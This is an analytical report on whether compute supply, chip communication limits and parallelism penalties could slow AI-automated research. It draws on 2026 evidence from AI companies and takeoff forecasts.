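Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor and compute replace each other at AI companies. They used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company keeps its research costs as low as possible, the CES function implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

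where $K$ is research compute, $H$ the number of employees, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, shows how strongly companies respond to prices. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads them to use 2% more compute per employee. Values above 1 mean that progress has no ceiling, and values below 1 correspond to a negative $\rho$.

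Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute one for the other. When they replaced compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

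The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive because models grew so fast. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending grew, as you would expect if they can easily replace one input with the other. But they still paid for the more expensive experiments instead of replacing them with labor, as you would expect if they can't do without them.

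One argument for the second version is that training compute changes the result completely, when it should make no difference if raw compute is the right input. But the data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most cases, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version fits the data almost perfectly.

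The first estimate isn't robust either. It fell to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, though with equal weights that ceiling would be about 300 times today's pace.

### The parallelism penalty

Even with plenty of chips, a thousand researchers rarely achieve a thousand times as much as one. Several may try the same idea, they have to keep one another informed, and some work can't begin until other work is finished. Forecasters often represent this *parallelism penalty* with an exponent $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

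$$\text{effective labor} = s \times n^{\lambda}$$

Here $n$ is the number of workers and $s$ is their speed, both relative to today. Davidson has used an exponent of 0.7 in a model of takeoff. At that value, 1,000 times more workers increase effective labor $1{,}000^{0.7} \approx 126$-fold. With an exponent of 0.4, the increase is only 16-fold. Whitfill and Wu include a similar exponent in their theory but haven't estimated its size.

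Faster workers avoid most of the penalty. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast takes the same steps in the same order and remembers the earlier ones, so nobody has to explain anything or wait for a colleague. The table shows four ways to provide 1,000 times as much labor.

| Workers | Speed of each | Effective labor, $\lambda = 0.7$ | Effective labor, $\lambda = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 1× | 126× | 16× |
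| 100× | 10× | 251× | 63× |
| 10× | 100× | 501× | 251× |
| 1× | 1,000× | 1,000× | 1,000× |

On a fixed stock of chips, though, running copies faster greatly reduces their total output. In the earlier calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, 128 chips could write either one text at 776 tokens per second or about 12,000 texts at 28 tokens per second each. With an exponent of 0.7, the slow copies would supply 26 times as much effective labor as the single fast one. With an exponent of 0.4, they would still supply about 1.5 times as much, so a developer would choose the fastest possible copies only if research were even harder to divide. Intermediate speeds could do better than either.

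Faster thinking also doesn't shorten experiments. If half of the time in a research project is spent waiting for training runs, infinitely fast researchers could at most double its pace.

The parallelism penalty and a shortage of chips can be combined by using effective labor as $L$ in the CES function. With 1,000 times more workers at today's speed:

| | No penalty | $\lambda = 0.7$ | $\lambda = 0.4$ |
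|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are a tight limit ($\rho = -0.5$) | 3.8× | 3.4× | 2.6× |
| Chips are a loose limit ($\rho = 0$) | 32× | 11× | 4.0× |

The penalty matters much more when chips only loosely limit research, because when they limit it tightly, most of the extra labor would be wasted even without the penalty.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

OpenAI's agents already do a good deal of research work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a report the company published in November. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable ones.

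In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. But running time is a poor measure of effective labor. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and low-quality output, and someone has to check what the agents produce. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts it at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

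In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. The company's computing power had also grown, so agents alone can't explain the record. OpenAI describes compute as a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

In August, a security restriction suddenly forced researchers to cut the chips they used for reinforcement learning on the company's newest class of models by 59%. Within a week, work on other models had taken up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips are scarce, but it doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

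METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at another company, Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, though this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

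A speedup of 1.9 is also too small to show whether chips will become a tight limit. With a fixed stock of chips and equal weights, that speedup would require 4.9 times as much effective labor if the exponent is −0.5 and 3.6 times as much if it is 0. Nobody can measure effective labor accurately enough to distinguish these two cases.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the whole feedback loop is strong enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI ability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been increasing. A shortage of chips for experiments is one of several bottlenecks that could weaken the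 loop again.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest reported team of AI agents worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working in parallel, proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In 88 hours they wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would have taken a single agent a century at the same average speed.

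The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour, and each wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluids always flow smoothly and others to prove that they don't. It encouraged the groups to try various approaches, then used another AI system to collect their most useful insights and pass them on.

This shows that a very large team can make progress on one hard problem within days. We can't tell from this how large the parallelism penalty is, because OpenAI hasn't reported how long 1,000 agents would have taken. The work was also partly sequential. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave their solution to the larger team. OpenAI also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

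A proof search is probably easier to divide among agents than AI research. If 10,000 agents try different approaches and one succeeds, the failures of the others don't matter. An AI model depends on many improvements that have to work together, and two changes that each help on their own may not help when combined.

Proofs also take little compute to check. Another model translated this proof into a form that a computer could verify, which took 17 hours in total, and the check gave a definite yes or no. Testing a new training method may require a large experiment, and the result is noisy and may not hold for bigger models.

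The agents didn't compete for experimental equipment, since they mostly needed chips to generate text. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost about $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that rate, the text generated for the Navier–Stokes proof would cost about $6.5 million. By contrast, ten thousand AI researchers who each ran a one-day experiment at a ten-thousandth of frontier scale would occupy the largest site in the world for more than three months.

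Some AI research resembles a proof search. For example, each attempt to make a program run faster on a single chip gets a quick, clear score, so thousands of agents could try different versions at once. Research that depends on large training runs is much harder to divide among so many agents.

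## Putting the limits into a forecast

A forecaster can include communication limits in a projection of AI progress by adding one variable, the utilization of the chips in the largest training runs. The effect on the forecast depends on when utilization starts to fall, how steeply, and how much of AI progress comes from very large runs.

### A small model

The usable compute of a training run is

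$$C = n \times p \times t \times u$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ the peak speed of each, $t$ the length of the run and $u$ the utilization. For the largest current site, three months at 40% utilization gives about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

Usable compute grows as fast as the stock of chips if utilization stays constant. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's theory, utilization is constant only below the cliff. Above it, utilization falls as $n^{-1/4}$ or $n^{-1/3}$ while bandwidth is the bottleneck, and as $1/n$ once latency is.

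Suppose the number of chips grows fourfold a year, so that a 64-fold increase takes three years at constant utilization. While bandwidth binds, usable compute grows only $4^{3/4} = 2.8$ or $4^{2/3} = 2.5$ times a year:

| Regime | Annual growth in usable compute | Time for a 64-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cliff | 4× | 3 years |
| Bandwidth binds, utilization falls as $n^{-1/4}$ | 2.8× | 4 years |
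| Bandwidth binds, utilization falls as $n^{-1/3}$ | 2.5× | 4.5 years |
| Latency binds | 1× | never |

The middle rows are somewhat pessimistic because they assume the model and batch stay the same. If developers use the extra chips to train wider models, whose bigger matrices are easier to divide, usable compute grows about 3-fold a year and the increase takes 3.75 years.

Part of the growth comes from faster chips, which don't require a developer to divide the work more finely. At recent rates, with 2.2 times as many chips each year and each chip 1.6 times as fast, a 64-fold increase would take 3.3 years without a bandwidth limit and 3.9 to 4.2 years with one. The delay is then 7 to 11 months instead of 12 to 18. But this holds only if memory and network bandwidth improve as fast as arithmetic speed, and they haven't for 8-bit training.

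A one-time loss of utilization matters much less than a continuing decline. If utilization falls by half and then stays there, fourfold annual growth makes up for it in six months. Failures could cause such a loss. In Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs, restarting the whole cluster after each failure would have cut useful arithmetic from 46% of peak speed to about 20%, a loss that fourfold annual growth would offset in about seven months.

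### When the slowdown would begin

The next table starts with a run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in late 2026 and places the cliff at Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's original $2 \times 10^{28}$.

| Late in the year | No cliff | Utilization falls as $n^{-1/4}$ | Utilization falls as $n^{-1/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $5 \times 10^{27}$ | $5 \times 10^{27}$ | $5 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 2027 | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $2 \times 10^{28}$ |
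| 2028 | $8 \times 10^{28}$ | $6 \times 10^{28}$ | $5 \times 10^{28}$ |
| 2029 | $3 \times 10^{29}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 2030 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $5 \times 10^{29}$ | $3 \times 10^{29}$ |

By late 2030, the largest run would be 9 to 12 months behind schedule, and utilization would have dropped from 40% to between 10% and 14%. If the cliff is at $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, the estimate based on Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes, there would be no delay before 2031.

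A forecast should therefore treat the position of the cliff as uncertain. Five inputs need a probability distribution. At fourfold growth, an input that raises the cliff fourfold postpones it by exactly one year, which makes their effects easy to compare:

| Input | Effect of doubling it | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | cliff 4× higher | 1 year later |
| Number of layers | cliff 4× lower | 1 year sooner |
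| Length of the run | cliff 4× higher | 1 year later |
| Latency, where it sets the cliff | cliff 4× lower | 1 year sooner |
| Network bandwidth per chip, where it sets the cliff | cliff up to 16× higher | up to 2 years later |

Bandwidth has the strongest effect because doubling it halves the side of the smallest weight matrix that each node can process efficiently, and the cliff depends on the fourth power of that side. The full 16-fold gain is possible only if latency doesn't become the bottleneck first.

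As an illustration, suppose that the batch size could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and depth, run length and bandwidth by a factor of 1.5 each. These errors shift the date of the cliff by 1.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2 years respectively. If they are independent, their squares add up, and the combined error is

$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^2 + 1.2^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

A cliff at $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP would come in mid-2031 on the central estimate, with a range from 2029 to 2033. The cliff's location is uncertain by a factor of about 20 each way, but the range of dates is fairly narrow because compute is growing rapidly. Batch size contributes most of the uncertainty, so better measurements of the critical batch size would improve the forecast more than better data on any other input.

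A forecaster who wants more detail could replace the power laws with a simulator. *MLSYSIM* (2026), for example, treats the time each type of exchange takes and the physical layout of the network as separate limits. It uses constants for the layout, so it can't represent congestion that changes from moment to moment.

### How much of AI progress depends on large runs

A delay in usable training compute delays AI progress by the same amount only if all progress comes from larger training runs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. Some of the compute goes to reinforcement learning and experiments, which communication limits affect less.

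Let $s$ be the share of progress that depends on compute for *pretraining*, the initial training on existing text. If bandwidth slows the growth of that compute to a fraction $k$ of its normal exponential rate, then AI progress continues at

$$1 - s(1 - k)$$

of its normal pace. Here $k$ is 3/4 or 2/3, depending on how utilization falls. The table shows how long it would take to make three years' worth of progress.

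| Share of progress from pretraining compute | $k = 3/4$ | $k = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Half | 3.4 years | 3.6 years |
| A quarter | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |

If half of progress comes from compute and half of that from pretraining, a bandwidth limit that lasts throughout the period delays progress by only two to three months. The same reasoning applies to a one-time loss. If pretraining uses half of a developer's chips and its utilization halves, total usable compute falls by a quarter, which means a delay of two and a half months instead of six. Developers don't publish how they divide their compute, so choosing a row of the table takes judgment.

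The assumption that software progress would continue unchanged may be wrong. In the theory behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete. The paper supports the theory with data from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. In both, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, and at about the same rate.

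Under that theory, the first row of the table would apply even if software accounts for half of progress. But a shortage of chips would also reduce the number of experiments, whereas lower utilization in the largest runs doesn't make small experiments more expensive. The theory therefore fits a slowdown in chip supply better than a communication limit.

### What published forecasts include

Of the forecasts compared here, only Epoch AI's 2024 study of training in 2030 sets an explicit limit from delays within a training run. It found that power, chips and probably data would limit training before these delays did. Epoch AI has since examined two other causes of slower growth, and one is a limit on how long training runs can usefully last. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and this contribution will end when runs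 reach that limit.

The other cause is the time it takes to build data centers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year of lead time. A 64-fold increase would then take at least 1.8 years longer, more than even the steeper bandwidth limit would add. In the paper's example, a cluster that would be expected around 2030 by simple extrapolation arrives around 2035. Training runs might keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers can give them a larger share of their chips.

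Forethought's model leaves out the growth of chips altogether. It begins when AI systems have fully automated AI research and holds compute constant from then on. Each doubling of software efficiency changes the time needed for the next one by a factor of

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)}$$

where $r$ measures the returns to research and $p$ the diminishing returns to parallel labor. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. Both parameters include the parallelism penalty among researchers, but the model has no term for the utilization of chips. Forethought gives a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten.

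Communication limits could still affect those results by slowing large experiments. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers estimated that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. If the effect follows a power law, losing half the usable compute for experiments would slow research by about 14%, and three years of progress would take 14 months instead of 12. This is a small change compared with Forethought's uncertainty about the initial speedup in software progress, which ranges from 2-fold to 32-fold.

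Forethought also considers a version in which developers spend some of their software gains on faster retraining. It assumes elsewhere that the first fully automated researcher might take $10^{28}$ FLOP to train. On a fixed set of chips, a 90-day run of that size could shrink to about 45 days before reaching the original cliff, or to about two days with Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes. If the original cliff is right, communication would therefore start to limit retraining speed much sooner.

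The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimates how much effective compute AI systems need to automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they first derived this amount from time horizons and now prefer to use the speedup that AI gives software engineers. With either method, limits on large training runs would affect the forecast mainly through the growth of training compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) already expected that growth to slow in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

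The group's forecast became much more aggressive in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This agrees with METR's figures, since 80% of a 90% acceleration is 72%, or about 1.7 times the original speed. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

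They list six methods and don't describe any of them as having a separate limit for communication between chips. The table lists, in chronological order, their dates for a superhuman AI researcher and the dates when the largest runs would reach each ceiling if runs keep growing fivefold a year.

| Date | Forecast or ceiling |
|---|---|
| February 2027 | AI Futures Model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold acceleration |
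| July to September 2027 | Extrapolation of AI systems' research judgment |
| July to December 2027 | Extrapolation of research speedup per point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability |
| Late 2027 | Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on automated tasks |
| Late 2027 to late 2028 | *Original cliff, $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP* |
| Mid-2028 | Extrapolation of the labor speedup that staff report |
| Late 2030 to late 2031 | *Cliff with Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes, $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP* |
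| Early 2032 to early 2033 | *Original latency wall, $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP* |

Almost all of the forecast dates come before even the original cliff. Runs at that cliff would still have 80% of normal utilization, and the loss would mean a delay of about two months at fourfold annual growth. Communication limits are therefore not a good reason to reject a forecast of automated AI research in 2027. They could matter more afterwards, if automated researchers need large experiments or frequent retraining.

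Forecasts have also shifted in a single revision by about as much as the longest bandwidth delay calculated above. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The November forecast relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at communication between chips.

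### Counting the same cost twice

Trends in AI progress already reflect past communication overhead. Estimates of the largest training runs count the operations that chips actually performed, so they include the loss from running at around 40% utilization. Multiplying an extrapolation of those run sizes by 40% would count the loss twice and, if run sizes grow fourfold a year, add a false delay of eight months. A forecaster should adjust only for changes in utilization since the period the trend covers.

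The same mistake can happen with algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Developers achieved those gains on clusters with slow links, failures and limited batch sizes, and presumably passed over some ideas that needed too much communication. Subtracting a further penalty makes sense only if these constraints tighten. A measure of software progress based on the cost of reaching a given score already includes better utilization, so the forecast shouldn't add it again.

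In surveys, too, researchers who estimate how much faster they would work with unlimited AI labor may already allow for the time they spend waiting for experiments. AI 2027's estimates, which Forethought uses as one of its sources, explicitly include compute bottlenecks.

Delays from chip supply and from communication can also overlap. If shortages held growth in usable compute to 2.5-fold a year, the largest runs would take seven years to reach a cliff at $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, instead of four and a half at fourfold growth. Adding the two delays in full would overstate the slowdown, because a developer with fewer chips has less trouble coordinating them.

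### Is a slowdown visible yet?

METR measures AI progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

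These figures show no sign of a slowdown, though some people predicted one. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* likewise suggested that the acceleration might be a one-time effect of reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining.

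But the trend is weak evidence about communication limits, because the largest known runs are still too small to test them. GPT-6 Astra took about $10^{27}$ FLOP to train, a twentieth of the original cliff. The theory predicts no slowdown at that size, wherever the cliff is.

A slowdown would be hard to see at first. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. The milder bandwidth limit would reduce that to 8.5-fold. If the growth of the time horizon slowed in proportion, its doubling time would lengthen by 16%, from 3.6 to 4.2 months.

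A change of that size would be detectable with enough models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less reliable. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

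A one-time halving of utilization would be harder to detect. On the same assumptions, it would cut a model's time horizon to about half what it would otherwise be. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had an upper bound 2.3 times as high as the central value, so a drop of that size in a single model could be mistaken for measurement error.

Changes in task difficulty could also hide a slowdown or look like one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast past growth may reflect this easy stretch.

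Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR (2026) also notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. Progress on such projects could slow without affecting the trend.

Results on less tidy work are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a reason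 to doubt that time horizons measure useful research, but it isn't evidence of a communication limit, because such a limit would also affect the benchmark scores.

Faster research could also hide a slowdown. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If better algorithms caused that acceleration, they could keep benchmark scores rising even as each additional chip contributed less.

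### Measurements that should change a forecast

Direct measurements of training runs would be more informative than benchmark scores. The table lists the most useful ones.

| Measurement | Latest evidence | What should move the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization in the largest runs | 46% on 98,304 H100s in a short test | A fall below about 37% in a run near $10^{28}$ FLOP would support the original cliff |
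| Batch size | 63 million tokens at DeepSeek | Each doubling without a loss in learning moves the cliff a year later |
| Network speed compared with arithmetic | From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic grew more than twice as much as NVLink bandwidth | A widening gap brings the cliff closer |
| Length of full training runs | On trend for about nine months in 2027 | Halving the length brings the cliff a year closer |
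| Time lost to failures | An estimated 20–56% on about 98,000 GPUs, depending on the recovery method | Losses that grow with the cluster mean a continuing delay, not a one-time one |
| Pretraining's share of compute | Unpublished | A smaller share shortens every delay |

The 37% threshold is 80% of Meta's 46%, which matches how Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the cliff. The comparison works best between runs with similar chips, models and number formats, because all three affect utilization. Batch sizes are informative only alongside evidence of what the model learned, since a developer can always use a larger batch and waste part of it.

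A forecaster could also use several of these measurements together to work out why progress had slowed. If the number of chips kept growing on trend while utilization fell, communication or failures would be the likely cause. If utilization held steady while the number of chips grew more slowly, the cause would be chip supply, power or money. If both stayed on trend and AI systems still improved more slowly, the forecaster should look at algorithms, data or the benchmarks.
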